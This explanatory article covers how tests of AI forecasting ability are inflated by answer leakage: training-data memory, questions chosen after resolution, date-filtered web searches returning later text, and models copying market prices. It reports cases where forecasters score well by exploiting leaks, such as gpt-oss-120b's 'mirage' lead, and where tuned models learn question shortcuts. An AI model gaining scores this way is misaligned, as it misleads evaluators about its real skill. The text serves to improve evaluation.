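# Leakage of crowd prices and later news into tests of AI forecasting ability

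## What is a forecasting test, and how can its answers leak?

An AI forecaster is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that assigns a probability to a future event, such as a central bank cutting rates or a candidate winning an election. A forecasting test asks the model about a set of such events, waits for the outcomes or looks them up, and scores how closely the probabilities match the outcomes. Researchers use these scores to rank models and compare them with people, and several studies have suggested that the models already rival human forecasters. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) urge caution about such conclusions for two main reasons. Information from after the supposed date of the forecast can reach the model, and even when it doesn't, a good benchmark score may not carry over to real-world forecasting, partly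 because the model may simply repeat forecasts that other people have published.

### From question to probability

The simplest forecaster is a model without tools that reads the question and answers from what it learned in training. Many systems add tools. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its model three: one to search a store of dated news articles, one to fetch an article's full text, and one to run Python code, for instance to calculate how often events of a given kind happen. The model writes a query, reads the results, reasons about them, and may query again before giving a probability for each possible outcome. Larger systems add more steps to this process. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) makes several forecasts of the same event, has a supervising model reconcile them, and then applies a statistical correction.

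It is often unclear how a forecasting system gets from evidence to a probability. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* that the usual search agent lists considerations for and against in prose and then attaches a probability, with no calculation connecting the two. Their system has to start from an explicit base probability and multiply the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. For example, a base probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not raises the odds to even, or 50%. Without such a record, a reader who sees only "85%" has little way of telling whether the number came from weighing evidence, from a half-remembered news report or from a betting site.

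### The Brier score

Most tests in this field use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's score on a test is the average over its questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

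The error is squared so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If an event's true probability is q, the expected score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted this property for weather forecasters, who could do well under other scoring schemes by hedging. He also wrote that forecasters who give only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them fool only themselves.

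Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score on a yes-or-no question. Tests with many-outcome questions still use that form. On one such question set, Ye and colleagues report an improvement from 0.731 to 0.626 for AlphaBet. The baseline for comparison is 0.771, the score on that set for spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes, not the 0.25 that a constant "50%" forecast gets on yes-or-no questions under the modern formula.

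Even on one scale, scores from different question sets are hard to compare because that second term depends on how likely the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so a test full of unlikely events produces low scores for everybody.

Calibration is a separate property. Among the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is useful, but it is easy to achieve without knowing anything about the events. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives the example of a sports market that puts every team at 50% in every match. Half of all teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are worthless. A market that named the winner with certainty and was wrong once in a hundred matches would be slightly miscalibrated, with a Brier score of 0.01.

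### Prices as probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on events. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. At a price of 70 cents, someone who thinks the event is 80% likely has reason to buy and someone who thinks it is 60% likely has reason to sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance. Polymarket and Kalshi run such markets for real money. Forecasting platforms don't use contracts. Metaculus, in *Less Noise, More Truth*, describes combining many people's forecasts so that individual biases offset one another. "Crowd forecast" here means either a market price or a platform's combined forecast.

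Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, doubted that the price at which a market balances should be called a probability. His model assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer with $1 gets three contracts, while a seller with $1 can cover only one and a half, because each sale risks 67 cents. The market then balances when there are two sellers for every buyer, so the price shows only that two thirds of the traders put the chance below 33%. The average belief among all traders could differ noticeably from 33%.

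Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders are more cautious than that. In their basic model, a trader's stake grows in proportion to wealth and to the gap between belief and price. Purchases therefore match sales only when the price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth if richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones. When they modeled other attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price typically stayed within about one point of the average belief.

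There is now a lot of data on how accurate traders' beliefs are. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports on a study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues of about one million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time across platforms and many subjects, though finer analysis showed systematic over- and underestimation in some consequential areas. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a comparison of Kalshi and Polymarket, also warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration from one subject to another.

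A calibrated market is sometimes badly wrong. On the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong roughly a 95% chance of winning, but David Crowley won (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). One such miss is little evidence of poor calibration, since about one in twenty favourites with those odds should lose, but the case is useful for showing what a leak does.

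### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the forecaster answers questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and the tester scores the answers after the events resolve. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard. But a live test can take months or years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model, and repeating it requires new questions because the old ones have resolved. Cao and colleagues ran live tests on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, but they ran one of their three models at a different time from the other two, so it answered different questions. Submitting the Polymarket price unchanged would have scored 0.1494 on one set and 0.1617 on the other. Anyone comparing the models' raw scores across the two sets would have to allow for that difference.

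A backtest uses events that have already happened. The tester picks a past date, the information cutoff, and asks for the probability that the model would have given then. Results are available the same day, and every new model can be tested on the same questions. For market questions, the tester can also compare the model's answer with a human forecast, the market price on the chosen date. However, the tester must ensure that no information from after the cutoff reaches the model. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of failure, in which a current model asked who will win the 2022 football World Cup names Argentina with near-certainty because its training data contains reports of the final.

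Nobody has settled how well a carefully sealed backtest predicts live results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists how closely the two agree as unknown for tests that replay the past from stored documents. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for financial questions, also treats this as an open problem in financial forecasting.

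### Where the outcome gets in

A question's timeline has four dates: the model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data is said to end; the day the question opens; the forecast date, which in a backtest is the information cutoff; and the resolution date. In a live test, they normally come in that order. A backtest changes this order because researchers do the actual work, from choosing the questions to running the model, after the resolution.

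| Date | Live test | Backtest | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | Before the forecast date | Possibly after the resolution | Memory leakage |
| Question opens | Outcome unknown to whoever writes or picks it | Tester may write or pick it with the outcome known | Selection leakage |
| Forecast date | The real present | A past day, with later pages already online | Search leakage |
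| Resolution | Still to come | Already past | |

Suppose that in December 2026 a researcher builds a backtest that includes the question of whether Hong will win the primary, and sets the information cutoff at the eve of the vote. If the model's training data runs to October, it probably includes the result. This is memory leakage, which Xu and colleagues call parametric leakage. It can happen even if the question itself never appeared in the training data. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain that the leak can come through any text written between the information cutoff and the knowledge cutoff. An October article about Crowley's campaign for governor would be enough to reveal the primary result. Zhang and Stadie count a question as exposed if it resolves between those two dates and as clean if it resolves after the knowledge cutoff. Even on a clean question,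 if the information cutoff is earlier than the knowledge cutoff, the model may have learned some news that a forecaster at the information cutoff could not have had.

The search tool can also leak the answer. A query about the two candidates might return Grigera Naón's article, and its headline and a price of 95% are together enough to reveal the answer. Restricting the search by date is the obvious defence, but it is unreliable.

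Selection leakage is harder to see because it can happen without the model seeing any forbidden document. If the researcher collected questions from news stories about upsets, a heavy favourite in the list is more likely than usual to have lost, and a model that recognises this pattern can use it in its forecasts.

### Someone else's forecast

Access to a crowd price is a different fault from access to later news. The price is public from the day the market opens, so in both live tests and backtests a model can look it up on the forecast date without seeing any later information or learning the outcome. In the Wisconsin case, a model that copied the 95% would have scored 0.9025, close to the worst possible score, while a model with leaked news could have scored zero, the best.

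Over many questions, though, copying the market price earns a good score. In the live tests of Cao and colleagues, the ordinary search agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.1028 on Kalshi questions, slightly better than the 0.1060 it would have scored by submitting the price at the moment of each forecast. This is not evidence that the agent copied the price, but a score of about 0.10 on those questions is weak evidence of skill, since a program that only copied prices would have done nearly as well. The price alone could account for all of the agent's performance except its 0.0032 advantage.

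Paleka and colleagues call the fault piggybacking and point out that it makes some claims circular. If the human benchmark is the crowd's forecast and the model can find that forecast, it can match humans without doing any forecasting. People on these platforms can see the crowd's number too, but they have an incentive to beat it. Testers therefore have to keep later news out, but they can let the model see a crowd price from the right date, even openly, provided that they measure the model's edge over the crowd rather than its bare score.

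An election market's price moves towards 0 or 1 as votes come in, so a backtest that supplies a price from even a few hours after the information cutoff may leak both the crowd's forecast and later news.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose a leak reveals the answers to a share f of the questions, and those questions are otherwise like the rest. The average score is then (1 − f) times the clean score plus f times the score on the leaked questions. If the clean score is 0.20, the score on leaked questions is 0.02, and f is 10%, the average is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.182.

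An improvement of 0.018 is larger than the margin by which the GPT-5.4 search agent beat the Polymarket price in tests by Cao and colleagues (0.1494 − 0.1342 = 0.0152). Differences of this size decide whether a system counts as better than the market, and a leak in one question out of ten could produce such a difference even if the system forecasts no better than the market.

The calculation can also understate the effect of a leak, because a leak improves the score most on questions where the model's clean forecast would have been wrong. A model that would have given 95% to an event that did happen can gain at most 0.0025 from knowing the answer, while the possible gain on the Wisconsin question was about 360 times as large. If the overall clean score stays at 0.20 but the revealed tenth are hard questions with a clean average of 0.40, the reported score falls to 0.162, and the leak's effect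 is more than twice as large as in the original calculation.

A leak can improve a model's score even if the model doesn't remember the result outright. Zhang and Stadie treat a partial leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from the probability the model would have given without the leak to the true outcome. This leaves a fraction 1 − w of the error, so the score, which is the squared error (lower is better), falls to (1 − w)² of what it would have been. Suppose an event happened and the model would have given it 40% without the leak, for a score of 0.36. If a vague trace of later news moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a drop of three quarters. Moving it only 30% of the way lowers the score by 51%.

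An auditor cannot work out the size of a leak from suspicious scores alone. Zhang and Stadie prove that any number of forecasts and outcomes from a backtest can fit equally well with no leak and with a very large one. A model may do well on events before its knowledge cutoff because it has seen the results, or because it legitimately knows more about the months leading up to them, and the data look the same in both cases. The auditor needs something from outside the test, such as a second model whose training data certainly ends before the events.

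## Can the choice of questions give away the answers?

A backtest can contain only questions that have resolved by the day of the test. This does no harm if a question would have resolved by then whatever the answer. But many questions can resolve early with one answer and only at a deadline with the other. If the deadline is after the day of the test, the question's presence in the test is a clue to its answer.

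Suppose 100 questions from 2024 have the form "Will X happen by 2036?", and 20 of the events have happened by December 2026. Those 20 questions have resolved "yes", while the other 80 are still open because their events have nine more years to happen. If a researcher builds a backtest from the resolved questions, every answer is "yes", and a program that always predicts 100% gets a perfect Brier score of 0. A careful forecaster who gave each event a 30% chance would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, far worse than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%, even if about 30 of the 100 events do happen by 2036.

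Paleka and colleagues explain this with a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade the reply, the answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040.

The clue can also point to "no". For example, a backtest in 2025 could include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, because her death in 2022 settled it. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until April 2026, when she would have turned 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health. From May 2026 onwards, including the question no longer gives away the answer, because the tester could have confirmed either one.

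### Early resolution in two question sets

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested a system that searches for news and then forecasts. Their test set has 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms, all opened after the start of June 2023 and resolved by January 2024. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions (about 35) had resolved early and needed no forecasting. One was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only be in the set if the answer was yes, because a "no" could not resolve until 2036.

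Early resolution doesn't by itself give away a question's answer. Another question in the collection of Halawi and colleagues asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. It lifted off on 20 April, so the question resolved ten days before its deadline. If the rocket had stayed on the ground, the question would have resolved "no" at the deadline, and a researcher in 2024 could still have used it.

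Halawi and colleagues knew that early resolution signals a "yes", so they chose simulated forecast dates that would not reveal it. They ask for up to five forecasts per question, at lengthening intervals between the opening date and the official closing date. For a question open for 70 days, the formula gives roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. If the event happens on day 42, they drop the last date. Spacing the dates between opening and resolution would have been easier and given every question five forecasts, but the dates would then have depended on when the event happened. The schedule removes that clue, but the Sudan question's presence in the set still gives away its answer.

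To use such a clue deliberately, a forecaster must know that it is in a backtest and roughly when the test takes place. A model might also learn to use the clue through training. The 3,762 training questions in the study by Halawi and colleagues had all resolved before June 2023, so a question with a distant deadline could be included only if it had resolved early. They then trained a model further on forecasts that had beaten the crowd. On long-range questions that had resolved "yes" early, those would be the forecasts that gave "yes" a higher probability than the crowd did.

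The possible effect is modest but not negligible. If a forecaster would have given those 35 or so events a 30% chance and the pattern raises that to 100%, its average score over the whole test improves by 0.038 × 0.49, or about 0.019. For comparison, the system trailed the human crowd by 0.030. The crowd could not use the pattern, because people made their forecasts while the questions were open, before anyone had decided which ones to keep. The selection also makes the crowd look worse than it was. Its low forecasts for long-range events count against it when the events happen early, while its equally low forecasts for events that have not happened are left out of the test.

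Paleka and colleagues found a larger share in the question set of *PROPHET* (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025), where at least 10% of the questions were trivial for someone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. Tao and colleagues have since replaced the set with 655 questions from Polymarket, so the 10% describes an older version. However, they still choose questions by resolution date. The new questions all resolved in January 2025, so any with a December 2025 deadline must have resolved eleven months early. When they describe how they collected the questions, Tao and colleagues discuss leaks through the model's training and through misdated articles, but not leaks through the choice of resolution date.

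PROPHET also uses the outcomes to select questions, which would be impossible in a live test because the answers aren't known yet. Tao and colleagues want questions whose answers a forecaster could infer from the news, so they score how strongly each article supports the correct answer. A language model estimates the probability of that answer if the reported event happens and if it is prevented, and the score is the first probability minus the second. A question enters the main part of the benchmark only if at least one article scores above 0.7. This removes questions for which no collected article pointed strongly to the outcome, as is the case with many real surprises. Only 43 of the 655 questions failed this filter, so the effect on forecasting scores is probably small.

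### Questions written from old news

Testers who run short of old questions can write new ones about past events. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) does this with a benchmark called Daily Oracle. The benchmark takes six news articles a day, and a language model writes two yes-or-no and two four-option questions about each suitable article. The article's publication date serves as the resolution date. By the end of 2024, Daily Oracle had 31,510 questions.

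A newspaper might report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but it usually wouldn't report that schools in Washington are staying open. Questions drawn from articles therefore concern events that happened, often in detail that nobody could have thought to ask about. One Daily Oracle question asks whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on one particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Considered as a forecast, the chance is tiny, but a forecaster who suspects that the question came from an article should say yes, and would be right. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of questions that nobody would have asked beforehand. They call this figure subjective, and it rests on their reading of the questions, with no fixed test of what counts as too specific.

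Dai and colleagues instruct the model that generates their questions to write one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" for each article, so a forecaster gains nothing by always saying yes. The wording can still give the answer away. One of their published examples asks whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". The answer is no, and the phrase suggests that the writer already knew who the witness was.

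A second language model then scores each question on seven criteria, including whether it was impossible to answer definitively before the article appeared. This criterion is hard to apply. Another published example is the question of how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 will cross, which astronomers had worked out long before. When four people rated a sample of 60 questions, their agreement on this criterion was 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Such measures can be low when nearly every item gets the same rating, so the raters may have disagreed less than the number suggests. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust the filter on this criterion, which is the most important one here.

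Closed companies create the opposite bias. Suppose a firm shuts down in early 2025. A question writer in 2024 could reasonably have asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. Few journalists write about closed firms, so a question writer working from late-2025 news will probably never produce that question. Investment researchers call this survivorship bias and have long known it from studies of mutual funds, where failed funds disappear from the records. As a result, a forecasting test penalizes a model too little for never considering bankruptcy.

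### How much a weak model can guess

To measure the clues in the wording, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on some of the questions and tested it on later ones. They gave it no news articles, and its original training predated the outcomes, so it should have had little ability to forecast them. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would be right half the time.

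The main text of Paleka and colleagues' paper reports that the classifier was over 80% accurate on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, but the appendix describing the experiment reports up to 80% on the four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%. The paper doesn't reconcile the two statements, but either result would be far above chance. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the classifier reached only 55% and 59%. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the Daily Oracle procedure with a newer model and better instructions, the classifier's accuracy on four-option questions fell to 55%, still more than twice the rate from guessing.

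Much larger models did worse on Daily Oracle than the small classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the eight that Dai and colleagues tested, answered 64% of the yes-or-no questions from 2024 correctly without access to news, and GPT-4 answered 57% correctly. The comparison is uneven because the classifier had been trained on questions from the same source and the large models hadn't. The results suggest that models without that training mostly failed to find the shortcuts, and that the danger is greater for a system whose developers tune it on such questions. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated any forecaster's reported performance, and that a flaw shared by all systems would not necessarily change their ranking, though some systems may exploit it more than others.

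The main finding of Dai and colleagues, based on Daily Oracle, is that a model's accuracy declines as the questions move further from its training data. This finding is also less exposed to shortcuts in the questions than a claim about forecasting skill would be, because a shortcut that is equally common in every year raises accuracy throughout and leaves the decline visible. Dai and colleagues defend generated questions on similar grounds, reporting that when they checked 50 raw questions from forecasting platforms, only 28% were well defined, and the mix of subjects changed from year to year.

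The audit's numbers have not changed since its first release in May 2025. Paleka and colleagues published the paper in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and an online summary of that version gives the same four figures. Dai and colleagues do not cite the audit in the July 2025 version of their paper, but they concede its central point, writing that questions made from news can overlook events that never occur and so never appear in the news. Halawi and colleagues published their paper more than a year before the audit.

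### Keeping questions that could have gone either way

For questions that people asked at the time, Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only those for which the tester could have verified every possible answer by the day of the test. In practice, the tester selects questions by deadline and ignores when they actually resolved. The question's writer sets the deadline before anyone knows the outcome, so the deadline cannot give the outcome away. Under this rule, the tester keeps the Starship question but cannot use the Sudan question until 2036.

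All hundred questions about 2036 also have to wait, including the 20 whose answers are already known. The test set of Halawi and colleagues might lose only a few dozen questions, but they would be the long-range ones, and a good record on events a few weeks away may be little evidence of skill at forecasting events years away. The supply of usable questions is also shrinking. Testers want events from after a model's knowledge cutoff, and the time between the cutoff and the test has become shorter as developers release models more quickly.

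Another common filter removes some questions that were open only briefly. Testers often discard questions that attracted few forecasters, to get rid of entries such as "Will I lift weights today?" On Manifold, more than half of the questions that resolved in each month of late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Many of these were reasonable questions that closed before a crowd had gathered.

Selecting questions by their deadline doesn't help when a question exists only because an article reported its answer. A partial remedy is to change the question so that it resolves the other way. Paleka and other colleagues had tried this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They turned news from July and August 2024 into questions, then changed a place or a name while keeping the subject and the dates. A question about school closures in Nevada could become one about Washington.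 This adds some of the non-events that newspapers leave out, but the altered question is still as oddly detailed as the original. The article also no longer contains the answer, which has to be found separately, and the automated search that Paleka and colleagues used for this made errors in 1–5% of cases.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses questions with short answers, such as a name, instead of yes-or-no questions. It also removes wording that reveals the answer. Always answering yes is useless here, but a forecaster can still infer from a question such as "Who will become the company's new chief executive by March?" that the company is going to appoint one.

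## How does later news get through a date-restricted search?

Backtests of forecasters that search the web usually restrict results by date. On Google, adding "before:2021-11-11" to a query should leave only pages from before that day, and other search engines have similar settings. But a search engine gives each web address a single estimated date, while the text at that address can keep changing, as Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*. A page can therefore pass the filter and still show the forecaster text written after the cutoff. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, carried out the first systematic audit of how often this lets later news through, and traced several leaks to their source.

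### New text on old pages

One Metaculus question in the audit, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. A Google search restricted to pages from before the question opened returned a database of North Korean missile launches from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The database first appeared in 2017, so it passed the filter. But the centre had kept adding launches, and the list now ran through 2023, so anyone reading it could look up the answer.

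The same problem is clearer with pages of share prices, whose text changes every trading day while the address stays the same. Chai and colleagues asked an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 index on 23 January 2026. With unrestricted search, it gave the exact figure, 53,846.87, in all three runs. In the run they traced, the number was in the first search result, an extract from a Yahoo Finance page, and the agent never opened a page. A date filter would let such a page through because of its old date.

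The new text can be outside the article itself. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article on nuclear deterrence in East Asia. Its main text contained nothing from after the cutoff, but a box of related articles beside it included a snippet about a North Korean launch in December 2023. A tester who extracted only the article's text would have missed this. Alur and colleagues found a similar case when they asked a search service about shares of Tapestry, a fashion company, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The reply included the share price on 23 July 2025, which the service had picked up from a live price display on a financial website.

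### Wrong dates and telling omissions

Some testers also check the date on the page itself, but this fails when that date is wrong. For a question from November 2021 about whether another state would join NATO before 2024, El Lahib and colleagues found a page that had a "last updated" date in 2020 but contained a passage about Finland joining in 2023. The address they list is for the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of candidates in the 2020 US presidential election, so neither the date nor the subject would have made a tester suspicious.

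Often a page has no publication date to check. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded about 102,000 documents from four commercial search services in September 2026, and only 36.8% of them had a publication date. A tester must therefore either throw away most of the evidence or let undated pages through. Among the dated documents, 6.7% had a date later than the day the service returned them. These were typically match previews that carried the date of the match, and the website later replaces the preview with the result.

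A page can also reveal an answer by leaving something out. Another Metaculus question, from October 2021, asked whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. Google returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, with no war in it. A model can reasonably infer that the answer is no, but only if the timeline is complete. A short article that didn't mention a war would be weak evidence. The page passed a filter set to 2021 even though its address contains "2025/06", which should have made the leak easy to catch.

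### Old pages chosen with hindsight

A search could leak later news even if every page were old and unaltered, because today's search engine selects which pages to show. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, a year before the COVID-19 outbreak. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

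Paleka and colleagues also searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. The first result was misdated. The second was an article about how the Electoral College works, and they attribute its appearance to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That is hard to prove, because Congress has long counted the electoral votes on 6 January. Their comparison of two other dates is more convincing. With results limited to before 2022, "October 7" returned prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" returned mostly ordinary material about the date and nothing on the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815. They present these cases as strong hints of ranking bias, but a handful of searches can't show how common it is.

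Such a bias could help a forecaster. Suppose that before the Wisconsin primary most articles treated Hong as the favourite and a few explained how Crowley could win. After Crowley's upset win, readers link to those few, and the search engine ranks them higher. A model that reads the top ten results then sees a larger share of articles explaining how Crowley could win than it would have seen before the vote. Checking the pages individually would not reveal the problem, because each article is genuine and was published before the vote.

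### How often it happens

El Lahib and colleagues took 393 questions from Metaculus tournaments that had resolved between 2021 and 2025. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each question, then ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo with the question's opening day as the date limit. They fetched the text of about 100 different pages per question, totaling 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. This gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

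Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored each page from 0 to 4 for how much its later information would help a forecaster. A page scores 0 if it has no later information or only irrelevant details, such as "Copyright 2024". The model's instructions illustrate the other scores with an imaginary question about whether two countries will both ratify a treaty by 2024. A page that gives a clue only by omission scores at most 3.

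| Score | Later information on the page | Example | Google: questions with a page at this score or higher | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renames a working group | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | One country joins a related initiative | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | A major clue, or part of the answer | One country's parliament introduces a ratification bill | 71.0% | 81.2% |
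| 4 | The answer itself | The official registry shows that one country has ratified and the other is not eligible | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo) contained some information from after the question opened, however trivial. The share was highest for questions opened in 2021 and 2022. On Google it was 46.3% for 2021, 46.5% for 2022, 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025, and on DuckDuckGo it was 47.1%, 48.0%, 31.4% and 27.7%. The set has no questions from 2024. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the decline to time, because a page from 2021 has had years to pick up new text. A recent cutoff therefore reduces the problem, but more than a quarter of the pages for 2025 questions still contained later information.

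These figures depend on the judge model's accuracy. Two people scored 134 of the pages by the same rules, and the judge gave the same score for 76.1% of them, counting 0 and 1 as equal because neither would help a forecaster. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. For identifying pages that reveal the answer, the judge's F1 score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and both missed pages and false alarms lower the score. But El Lahib and colleagues also used these pages while improving the judge's instructions, so the test was not independent. The sample also had at least 19 pages at every score, so it had a much larger share of revealing pages than an ordinary set of search results.

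False alarms matter here because one revealing page out of about 100 is enough for a question to count as having a leak. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 500, about 18% of questions with no revealing page would appear to have one. The judge could also have missed leaks in very long pages, because it received only selected passages from them.

The number of pages also explains an apparent conflict with Alur and colleagues, who estimate that only about 1.65% of the search results in their backtests leaked. At that rate, if leaks were spread evenly, reading 100 results per question would still expose the forecaster to at least one leak on 81% of questions. Whether a leak reaches the forecaster therefore depends heavily on how much it reads and what it searches for. When Alur and colleagues tried gpt-oss-120b as the forecaster in their system, 17% of its news queries returned later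 information, affecting 57% of the questions. It got a Brier score of 0.1076, well ahead of the next-best model, Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.1195. They attribute this lead to the leaks and call it a mirage. A ranking based on such a test would put the model best at finding leaks at the top.

### How much it improves a score

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts. They took 93 yes-or-no questions that had opened in 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, and for which Google had returned at least one page with a score of 4. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast each question several times, with a different selection of the pages each time.

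| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0, no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages the model did no better than without any, and barely better than a constant 50%. With strongly leaking pages its error score fell by more than half. The medians show that it was then within about 12 percentage points of the outcome on half of the questions, so a small number of bad misses account for most of the remaining error. These misses are odd, because every question had a page that supposedly stated the answer. El Lahib and colleagues think that a model with only two or three pages is more likely to misread one of them, and that the additional pages with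 a score of 3 corroborate the answer. Some of the pages may also have been mislabelled.

The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 comes entirely from questions with a known revealing page, and only 41% of the questions in the Google audit had one, so it doesn't estimate how much a typical backtest is inflated. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the few leaking pages are mixed in with dozens of clean ones, as they would be in an ordinary search. A forecaster that picked ten of the 100 pages at random would miss all the revealing ones on most questions that had any, although a good search agent doesn't pick at random.

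The two sets of pages differ in more than leakage. The model had 73 clean pages to work through on average, many of them perhaps irrelevant, but only five leaking ones, all of which the judge had found relevant. Part of the improvement could come from having fewer, more relevant pages. A fairer comparison would have used an equal number of equally relevant old pages.

Another problem is that gpt-oss-120b was both judge and forecaster. If it misread a page in one role, it probably made the same mistake in the other, which makes the labels fit the forecasts better than they should. El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge this. The judge was also given each question's outcome and gave high scores to pages that pointed towards it. A page with later but misleading news would have scored low and been left out of the leaking set, but a forecaster in a real backtest would have to deal with it.

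The clean pages provide a little evidence about ranking bias. Google had chosen them with hindsight, and the judge could not have removed that advantage because it looked only at their contents. Yet the pages left the model's score almost unchanged. Hindsight in the choice of pages therefore seems to have helped this model little on these questions, though a stronger forecaster might have benefited more.

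Tao, Li and Fan avoid most of these difficulties by comparing searches made before and after the event. They saved search results for open prediction-market questions, and once the events were over, they repeated two of the queries for each of 60 questions using the search services' date filters. They hid any results that showed the market price, which left the forecaster with about 15 results per search, including any that leaked later news. The filtered results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% of the questions on Serper, which passes on Google's results, 60% on Tavily and 92% on Exa.

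Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 when it forecast from results that Tavily had returned before the event. When it used date-filtered results from later searches, it scored 0.194 with Serper, 0.137 with Tavily and 0.080 with Exa. The improvements with Tavily and Exa were statistically significant, but the one with Serper was not. On Tao, Li and Fan's full set of 144 questions, the market price scored 0.176 and Gemini scored 0.218 using Tavily's results from before the event. Gemini was clearly worse than the market, but a tester who trusted Tavily's or Exa's date filter would probably have concluded that it was better.

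Their judge flagged 10% of questions even in results from before the event, where a leak was impossible. Most of these false alarms occurred because the deciding fact was already public or the judge mistook an earlier match for the one in question. The El Lahib audit has no such control group, and false alarms may make its percentages somewhat too high too. The ForecastGym sample is also narrow. Of its 60 questions, 44 are about sport and culture, where final scores appear online within minutes, and all 60 closed within two weeks. The short horizon does show, however, that it doesn't take years for later news to get into pages.

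### What happens when the leaking pages are deleted

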